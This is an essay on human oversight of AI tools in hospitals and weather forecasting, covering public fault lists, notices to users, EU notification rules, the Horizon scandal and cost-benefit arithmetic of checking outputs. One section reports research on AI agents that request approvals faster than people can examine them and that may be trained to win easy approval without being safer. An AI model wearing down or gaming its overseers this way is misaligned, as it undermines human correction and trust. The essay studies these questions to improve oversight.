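In the 2026 bulletins, forecasters treat AI models much like other models. On 25 May, the Weather Prediction Center built the first part of its forecast mainly from the European physics model, the European AI model and the GFS. On 30 October, the center again included AI models in its blend and singled out the Canadian model for moving a Pacific system faster than the rest. On 10 March, it found no notable outliers and used a general blend. The United States also runs its own AI models, and NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, has one system that combines AI and physics-based forecasts.

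*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, by Novak, Bailey and colleagues, found that the centre's human forecasts were better than raw output from single model runs. The study predates AI models and did not test whether the centre's advice improved anyone else's forecasts. Such advice is also usually easier to act on in forecasting than in a hospital, because a forecaster who hears that the GFS looks wrong already has other models on the screen, whereas a radiologist rarely has several AI tools for the same scan.

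### A public list of known faults

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes lists of its models' lasting faults. It put its AI model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model, IFS. Its public list *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* covers the version of AIFS that produces one forecast at a time. New entries are green. Entries that no longer apply turn grey but stay on the page because someone studying old forecasts may still need them.

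One entry covers false rain that the model predicted day after day, under clear skies, at certain points, including one in the Fens in England and one in southern Mongolia. The excess was usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. It did not appear in every forecast, and when real rain was on the way, the false rain seemed to be added to it. ECMWF traced the problem to training that had put too much emphasis on soil moisture. It trained a new version with a hundredth of that emphasis, and this version no longer predicted the false rain and was about as accurate overall.

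This entry could be very useful to a user in Mongolia, but its end date is unreliable. The list dates the repair to July 2025. According to ECMWF's notices to users, the new version went live on 31 July, a technical problem forced a reversal the next day, and the relaunch was due on 27 August. A researcher who trusted the list could mistake false rain in a mid-August forecast for a real prediction.

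The lists are also better at describing faults than at recommending alternatives. *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, ECMWF's list for its AI ensemble, warns of unphysical patterns beyond ten days, especially over high ground. ECMWF promises to investigate but does not name a better forecast to use in those cases. Professional forecasters can probably choose one themselves, and ECMWF has also run webinars to help them. Haiden (2025), a presentation from that series, includes the AI models' known issues on the programme, along with basic explanations and case studies.

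ECMWF kept a similar list for its physics model years earlier. In an old copy, it warned that the model underestimates rain on mountains and referred to an upgrade in early 2016. The AI lists therefore apply an established routine to a new kind of model. ECMWF updated all of them in May 2026, when it released new versions of both systems.

Even an organisation with these habits can be late. In July 2025, ECMWF (2025) apologised for not telling users sooner about a soil moisture fault in the physics model, which it had fixed as an emergency on 14 May. An earlier notice, about temperatures on its ten-day charts, was much better. ECMWF had accidentally swapped two sets of ground heights when it moved its operations to Bologna on 18 October 2022. It sent the notice on the day it found the error, and explained that the 15-day charts were correct and that the error was negligible on flat land but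 could be large in mountains. However, the notice gave the date of the repair as 4 January 2022, presumably meaning 2023, which put the repair nine months before the fault began. A second person should check the dates in a notice, because users will rely on them to decide which old outputs to distrust.

### Does the information change what users do?

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people make better decisions when they know where an AI system tends to fail. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some had an AI system's answers, and some had the answers plus descriptions of where the system tended to fail.

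Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only two of five items in one weak group and one of five in another. In the bird task, for example, it confused two kinds of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared only on items from the weak groups and stated how often the AI was wrong on that type of item. All participants who had AI help were told the AI was 90 per cent accurate, although its accuracy across the 30 items was 73 per cent.

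People with AI answers and descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90 per cent. This is limited support for descriptions, because adding them to the AI's answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The clearest benefit was on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that loss.

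A warning that an AI is often wrong needs to tell users what to do instead. In the review task, the AI was right on only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so participants who always reversed the AI's answer would have been right on four in five. Yet the descriptions made no significant difference on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. "The model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" is correct, but "choose the opposite answer" would have been more useful.

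Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be actionable, simple and limited to common or serious faults. They also argue that knowing where the AI was weak made people rely on it more elsewhere, but that reliance was not significantly different from that of the group without descriptions. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly either. The participants were online workers doing a low-stakes task, and a radiologist might notice more of the failures unaided.

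Later work gives little reason to rely on a general warning. *CRiDiT* (2026) tracked people's trust in an AI system while the system changed. On 16 of the 25 occasions when the system got worse, the user's trust did not change. Experts and non-experts responded alike. The study also tested a fixed warning. When people trusted the system too much, the warning alone left their trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. When a prompt accompanied the warning, trust changed on 19 of 21 steps, but it rose on 14 and fell on five. Getting users' attention is therefore easier than correcting their trust. The numbers are small, and trust is only an indirect measure of what people do.

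*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates three responses people can have to evidence of AI error: being sceptical, checking the answer, and changing how much they rely on it. A hospital that asks radiologists whether they found a notice worrying measures only scepticism. It would learn more by counting how many scans from scanner 3 a radiologist looked at within 15 minutes.

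Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would help a hospital most, which would give some professionals a specific notice about a new fault partway through their work and others a vague one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes close. It compared an AI tool that failed on hard tasks, as people expect, with one that failed on easy tasks, but it leaves telling participants about the pattern to future research. For now, the case for specific notices rests on a few experiments with mixed results and on the fact that users cannot follow an instruction they never received.

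### When users stop reading the warnings

If an overseer reports every suspicion, users will soon stop paying attention. The hospital that watches ten subgroups, each with its own alarm, gets at least one false alarm in 25 per cent of normal months. If a real fault begins in 2 per cent of months and every alarm leads to a notice, staff will have about 12 months with false notices for every real fault. They will have been right to ignore the notices for about four years before the real fault occurs.

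The overseer can avoid most of this by checking an alarm before telling everyone. The check often takes less than a day. When the possible harm is too great to wait, the notice should say that the fault is only suspected. It makes sense to interrupt users only when they need to do something differently today. Other information can go on a list like ECMWF's, where those who want it can find it.

The same applies to warnings on single cases. If a banner about scanner 3 appeared on every head scan, it would be irrelevant nine times out of ten, and radiologists would learn to ignore it. The banner should appear only on scans from scanner 3, and it should disappear as soon as the tool works on those scans again, because people who see outdated warnings learn to ignore later ones.

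The Weather Prediction Center publishes its advice every day and doesn't obviously have this problem. Forecasters use its discussions as part of their normal work, and the discussions don't interrupt anything. A hospital could do the same by adding one line about its AI tools to the daily handover, which would usually say "no known problems".

### When users abandon a tool that still works

The opposite failure is that users stop using the tool altogether after hearing of a fault. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

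At the hospital, if the fallback is wrong on 8 per cent of scans, using it for every scanner causes more errors than leaving the faulty tool on everywhere. A vague notice that frightens everyone into switching to the fallback could therefore be worse than no notice. A precise notice prevents about a quarter of the errors because users switch only for the faulty scanner.

ECMWF's AI model has known faults but is still worth using. Its errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the physics model for most variables, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. It is also much better at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go, but it tends to underestimate how strong the cyclone will be. Forecasters who know both of these things can take the track from the AI model and use another source for the strongest winds. If they were told only that it underestimates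 strength, they might stop using the model and lose the better track forecast.

A notice should therefore say what the tool is still good for, and compare it with what people would use otherwise. Whoever issues the notice has to check that the tool still works for those uses before saying so. In the sample notice, the hospital had reviewed scans from the other scanners before it told staff to keep using the tool with them.

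*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which telling users about an update helped repair their trust after a failure, and another in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Together, these findings suggest that announcing an update when a tool returns to service may restore users' trust whether or not the update worked. The notice that ends an incident should therefore include the result of the retest, such as "9 errors in 200 scans, against about 10 before the fault".

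### The Post Office and Horizon

An organisation may also tell users nothing because it fears losing their confidence. In 1999, local branches of the British Post Office began using Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software, not AI, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran many of the branches, had to make up any shortfall the Post Office held them responsible for. When Horizon showed money missing, many paid from their savings. Others lost their branches, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting.

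Faults in the software could create shortfalls. Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors, but subpostmasters could not consult it. Many later described calling the helpline and hearing that nobody else had the problem. A subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts and had no way to discover that the same thing was happening elsewhere. People with figures from many branches were in the position of a system-level overseer, but did not pass on what they knew.

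A public inquiry chaired by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted, and found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal.

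In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault in the newer version of Horizon that had made discrepancies disappear from the accounts of dozens of branches. The meeting came to light in a High Court case before the inquiry. The notes listed the risks of the fault becoming widely known, including that branches might lose confidence in the system and that it might affect legal cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. The subpostmasters in those cases were the users who most needed to know about the fault.

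A notice with the same items as the head CT example would have named the affected branches, the dates, the direction of the error and what would happen to past shortfalls. That last item would have meant repaying money and reopening convictions. What will happen about past errors is probably the hardest part of any notice to get approved, so an organisation should not leave the decision to the people who would have to pay for those errors or defend them in court.

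Horizon was an extreme case, and a hospital has no similar reason to prosecute its radiologists. But the hospital may worry about complaints from patients whose scans it has to reread, and the company that sold the tool may worry about how other customers will react. The overseer's power to notify users without anyone's approval helps keep these worries from delaying or preventing a warning.

### Who has to tell whom under EU law

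Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require several kinds of notification, most of them between hospitals and providers or from either to a public authority. Tools that are medical devices also come under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two laws using the example of a tool that sorts prostate scans.

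| Rule | Who tells whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider tells distributors and, where applicable, deployers | The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements |
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider tells the authorities | The system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer tells the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspends use | The deployer has reason to think that using the system may present such a risk |
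| AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer tells the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | The deployer identifies a serious incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider tells the authority | A serious incident: within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer tells users in a field safety notice | The manufacturer takes corrective action to make a device safe |

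Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. They would report missed bleeds that seriously harmed patients under the Medical Device Regulation, which has similar deadlines. Shojaei and colleagues note that a manufacturer must report even if it is unsure whether the incident qualifies, and may send an incomplete first report.

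None of the three AI Act articles explicitly requires anyone to tell the radiologist about a problem with a tool. Article 20 requires the provider to inform the hospital, and Article 26(5) requires the hospital to inform the provider and the authority. Users would almost certainly notice if the hospital suspended a tool, but Article 26(5) does not require the hospital to explain how the tool erred, name a fallback or deal with past decisions. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that the Act does oblige hospitals to make sure patients and staff know when they are dealing with an AI system. That does not tell staff when the system has stopped working.

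The field safety notice comes closest to filling the gap. It describes the risk, the affected software versions and the steps that users must take. Unless the matter is urgent, the manufacturer normally submits the notice to the authority for comment before issuing it. The notice becomes public. In the prostate example, the manufacturer might issue a notice that the tool misses more cancers under one scanner protocol. The hospital would then send those scans to radiologists instead of using the tool to rule out cancer.

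But a manufacturer sends this notice only when it takes corrective action. If the hospital's own scanner update caused the fault, the manufacturer may conclude that its product needs no correction. The manufacturer also cannot know who is reading scans at a given time, so someone at the hospital has to forward any notice it sends. Shojaei and colleagues advise hospitals to route such notices to the relevant teams.

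The deadlines are also too long to protect current patients, because lawmakers wrote them for reports to authorities. In 15 days, scanner 3 produces about 50 head scans. If the tool's error rate on those scans has risen from 5 to 25 per cent, it will make about ten extra errors. Staff should save the affected scans, the tool's outputs and the software version for the investigation, but they can do that and warn their colleagues on the same day.

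A hospital can fill the gap with its own rule. The role description for the head CT overseer already includes the power to tell radiologists and emergency staff about a pause and the fallback. The hospital could require the overseer to give this notice within one hour of any pause and to confirm that the next shift has received it.

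## Whether human oversight is worth having

All of this work takes expert time, and experts who oversee a system sometimes overrule outputs that were right. A hospital could reasonably ask whether it should bother. The case for human oversight rests on five premises:

1. AI systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Experts have information that the system lacks.
3. Experts notice when the system fails.
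4. Experts can act on what they notice.
5. The harm they prevent is greater than the harm and cost they add.

The case needs all five, and checking single outputs may fail a premise that judging the whole system passes.

### Unforeseen failures and what experts know

The evidence for unforeseen failures is strong. Law professor Nicholson Price cites a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, the model had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes image classifiers that fail on X-rays of children's wrists, where growing bone looks different from adult bone.

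An overseer can recognise the effects of a fault without having predicted its cause. The nurses at Michigan, for example, only had to see that alerts had multiplied. This is a reply to sceptics who argue that an overseer doesn't know what to look for if nobody foresaw the fault, and that software can check for it more cheaply once people know about it.

Experts also often have information that the system lacks, such as how the patient looks today or whether the family can manage a treatment at home. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. However, experts' information advantage shrinks as hospitals connect AI systems to more of the patient's record, and in some tasks experts never had one. For example, a pathologist and an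 AI model that examine the same slide have much the same information.

People who know more than the software can still make decisions worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews evidence on American judges who see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. The judges know more about the defendant than the software does, but they often override recommendations to release, which raises detention rates. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

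How much an expert can add probably depends on the decision. Green separates pure prediction from decisions that involve weighing conflicting goals in an individual case, where human discretion matters more. For example, detecting a bleed on a scan is prediction, while deciding whether to operate on a frail patient with a bleed involves weighing conflicting goals.

### Noticing a failure and acting on it

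People who judge one case at a time are poor at noticing that a system has failed. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment remarked that the AI had become less reliable, and Allegheny's workers apparently never realised that their tool was faulty. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that clinicians are badly prepared to oversee medical AI. He told Michigan Law that they are prone to automation bias, that they don't have time to double-check, and that many physicians trained before anyone taught the subject.

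Records from everyday practice are harder to interpret than experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at a health system that was introducing an AI tool. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the tool reported in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking.

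Follow-up scans don't settle whether the radiologists or the tool was right. Where radiologists had reported a clot that the tool had not, both found no clot in 54 per cent of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Fewer than 4 per cent of patients had a follow-up scan.

This objection is much weaker against experts who review samples and use alarm rules, because those methods don't depend on anyone's impression of the last few cases.

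Noticing an AI tool's error also doesn't help if acting on it is too much work or risk for the expert. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagines an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid that an AI tool marks as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's answer could lead to a needless biopsy, but rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient, and facing liability if the tool was right. A hospital can make overriding easier and protect the people who do it, but that doesn't help where there is no expert. Price points out that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value to a clinic with no ophthalmologist if one has to check every answer.

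### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Suppose an overseer corrects 40 per cent of a system's wrong outputs and spoils 3 per cent of its right ones by replacing them with wrong answers. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong outputs the overseer corrects, and s the share of right outputs the overseer spoils. The gain in correct decisions per 1,000 is

1,000 × [c × e − s × (1 − e)]

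| System's error rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Change in correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 29.4 | −21.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | +13 |
| 20% | 80 | 24 | +56 |

The gain is zero when

e = s ÷ (c + s) = 0.03 ÷ 0.43

or about 7 per cent. Below that error rate, the overseer makes decisions worse overall, despite rarely spoiling a right answer, because a reliable system gives the overseer few errors to correct and a great many right answers to spoil.

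When a system is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time, checking every output results in eight or nine fewer correct decisions per 1,000 in an ordinary month, but 56 more per 1,000 in a month when a malfunction has raised the error rate to 20 per cent. Whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on how long malfunctions last.

Checking every case is worth most to an organisation that does not monitor the system as a whole. Suppose a hospital's system makes 1,000 decisions a month and malfunctions after 50 normal months. If the hospital reviews 100 random cases a month and sets an alarm at ten errors, it will almost certainly discover a fault this large at the first review after the malfunction. Over those 51 months, the system alone would make 2,700 errors, compared with about 3,070 if an overseer checked every output. If nobody monitored the system as a whole and the fault lasted eight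 months, the system alone would make 4,100 errors, compared with about 4,080 with the overseer.

These figures count every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. Earlier, the hospital with the head CT tool counted a missed bleed as 20 units of harm and a false flag as one. Suppose its overseer corrects wrong outputs and spoils right ones at the same rates as before, whether or not the tool flagged the scan. In a normal month, the overseer prevents 58 units of harm and adds about 83, mostly by dismissing real bleeds that the tool had flagged. An overseer who may add flags but not remove them prevents 40 units by finding two missed bleeds and adds about 26 through new false flags. Even when the tool is working normally, this limit turns a net loss of about 25 units into a net gain of about 14.

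None of this includes the cost of the expert's time.

### AI alone, experts alone, and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better performer of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

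The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with Cabrera and colleagues' experiment on fake hotel reviews and birds, shown in the first two rows below.

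| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Reading lung tissue | 83.2% | 97.7% | 91.7% |

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although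 those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

The table's third row comes from a randomised trial with 70 physicians, reported by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. A version of GPT-4 compared its own analysis of each case with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. The physicians' scores rose from 75 per cent with conventional resources to 82 or 85 per cent with the AI's help, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The AI's score alone was not significantly different from the physicians' scores with its help. When physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent. This is a good result for working together, but GPT-4 is an old model, and physicians would have less to add to a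 newer one.

In the last row, from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was far more accurate than the pathologists. It almost never misled them, as a pathologist was right alone but wrong with its help in only 0.6 per cent of readings. But pathologists using the model were still six percentage points less accurate than the model alone, because they often rejected its correct answers. The formula puts the share of correct answers they rejected between 6.1 per cent, if they corrected none of the model's errors, and 8.5 per cent, if they corrected all of them. Even if they corrected every error, the model would have to be wrong in about 8 per cent of cases before their checking improved accuracy.

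In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US physicians written cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those who could not, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out good suggestions that the AI had made. They also thought of good steps that the AI had missed, but the usual way of working together wasted much of this contribution. A plan combining the good steps from both would have scored higher than either alone.

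The AI still needed checking, because in the same study, following the advice of the systems tested could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, and an overseer can easily miss those.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three others. They argue from results like these that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical tasks autonomously by 2030, and they cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. One of the four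 runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes him asking whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, but their preference doesn't rebut the argument about accuracy.

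The studies mostly measure AI systems that are working normally, so they capture the drawbacks of checking in ordinary months but not its benefits during a malfunction. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. It also compares medicine with chess, where AI alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But the rules of chess never change, while an AI system used in medicine can be replaced with a new model over a weekend.

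### When oversight wears down the overseer

The overseer's performance can decline too. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. An agent may ask its user to approve actions faster than anyone could examine them, until the user approves almost without reading. Meanwhile, the user does less of the work and loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

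If the overseer in the earlier example came to correct only 20 per cent of errors while still spoiling 3 per cent of right outputs, the break-even error rate would rise from 7 to 13 per cent. An overseer who approved everything would have no direct effect on accuracy, but other people might take less care because they believed someone was checking.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could produce agents whose plans are easier to approve but no safer.

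One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't establish how quickly people get worse at overseeing agents. Some of the evidence for that decline comes from developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is theoretical or uses artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study what people do in real settings.

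Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would work even if the overseer were tired. An organisation can rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, plant known errors, and make sure whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from it. It can also ask for fewer approvals by letting the agent take harmless steps freely and grouping related actions for one careful review.

### Alternatives to checking every output

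A hospital that doubts the value of checking every output has several other options.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert checks every output | Can stop an error before it reaches the patient | Spoils right outputs; uses the most expert time |
| An automated monitor tracks inputs and outputs | Covers every case cheaply | Misses faults that leave the usual patterns unchanged |
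| A second AI model checks the first | Covers every case quickly | May make the same mistakes; can also spoil right outputs |
| The system withholds doubtful outputs | Keeps some wrong advice from users | Users may miss more cases |
| An expert judges the system from samples | Measures errors directly in a few hours a month | Comes too late for the patients already affected |

A second model used as a checker will also reject some right answers, so the same calculation applies to it as to a person. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five general-purpose AI models interpreted one head CT scan and then graded each other's answers. One model diagnosed a recent stroke and another an old one, and these diagnoses would call for opposite treatment. A test with a single scan shows only that such disagreements happen. When they do, someone still has to decide which model is right.

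The second opinion also has to be independent. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the effect of withholding doubtful AI predictions from clinicians making treatment decisions. The clinicians were right 62 per cent of the time by themselves, 50 per cent when they saw wrong predictions, and 55 per cent when the system withheld those predictions. But when predictions were withheld, they still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did by themselves, perhaps because they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't need treatment.

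Some clinics have the AI check the clinician instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians with an AI tool that reviewed their decisions made 12.7 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who rated the records. The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (κ = 0.26), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. This arrangement makes most sense when the clinician has information that the AI lacks. It does not specify who will notice if the AI begins to fail.

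Price prefers a larger change for the long term. He wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal supervision by clinicians, so that it can be used where clinicians are scarce, and he wants experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Experts would then measure errors across many cases, which they do best, instead of trying to catch individual errors, their weakest task. This means accepting that some patients will be harmed by errors a person would have caught. Price adds in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that medical AI errors often go unnoticed and that health systems have no obvious way to share those they find, so auditing at one hospital may not protect patients at the next.

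A hospital could also alternate between the two kinds of oversight, relying on sampling while the system works normally and having experts check every output after an alarm until the system is repaired or suspended. It would pay for case-level checking mainly in the months when checking improves decisions. But people who rarely check outputs may have lost some of their skill by the time the alarm sounds.

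For now, this arrangement suits reliable systems whose individual errors do limited harm. Where one missed output could kill someone, a hospital has good reason to have a person review every case, preferably one who can add a warning but not remove one.

### Who answers for the decision

Some people would want a human in charge even if that made decisions slightly less accurate. They argue that someone who loses a benefit or goes to prison because of a decision is owed reasons, a chance to object, and a person or institution that must answer for mistakes. On this view, people must remain responsible because software can't owe anyone an explanation or accept a penalty. The same reasoning would apply even if the software were more accurate than any official.

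*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) stresses that lawmakers may want a person involved for many different reasons, and should say which. Explaining a diagnosis kindly to a patient is valuable, for example, but it is a different job from finding errors. The paper also warns against the "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by simply adding a human.

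In practice, the wrong person is often held accountable. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator takes the blame and the system's reputation survives. Its examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

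Green argues that rules requiring human oversight make this worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents, and found that they restricted fully automated decisions, stressed human discretion, or demanded "meaningful" human input without defining it. He says people are bad at correcting algorithms, so such rules give false reassurance and make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. The rules also shift blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it.

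His example from Detroit is hard to dismiss. Police there arrested a man because of a wrong match from facial recognition software. Both the software's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Nobody should be using a tool with that error rate, but an overseer can do the most good with one. The overseer in the earlier example would improve about 383 of every 1,000 decisions, far more than with any good system, and would still leave 577 wrong.

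Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, but it upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Judges have no reason to consider a score if it isn't allowed to change the sentence.

These critics object to holding the person nearest the system accountable for choices that others made, but none of them shows that nobody should be accountable. *Who's really in the loop?*, a comment in *The Lancet*, proposes shifting liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and giving community-owned bodies the authority to suspend harmful tools. Someone would then still be accountable, but clinicians would not have to sign off on every output.

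Green would require agencies to justify a tool before adopting it, with evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and then to submit that justification for public approval. His proposal concerns governments, but a hospital could do something similar. Before launching a head CT tool, it could test its radiologists by planting errors in the tool's results. It could then publish how often they corrected wrong results and how often they changed right results to wrong ones, along with the name of the executive who approved the purchase.
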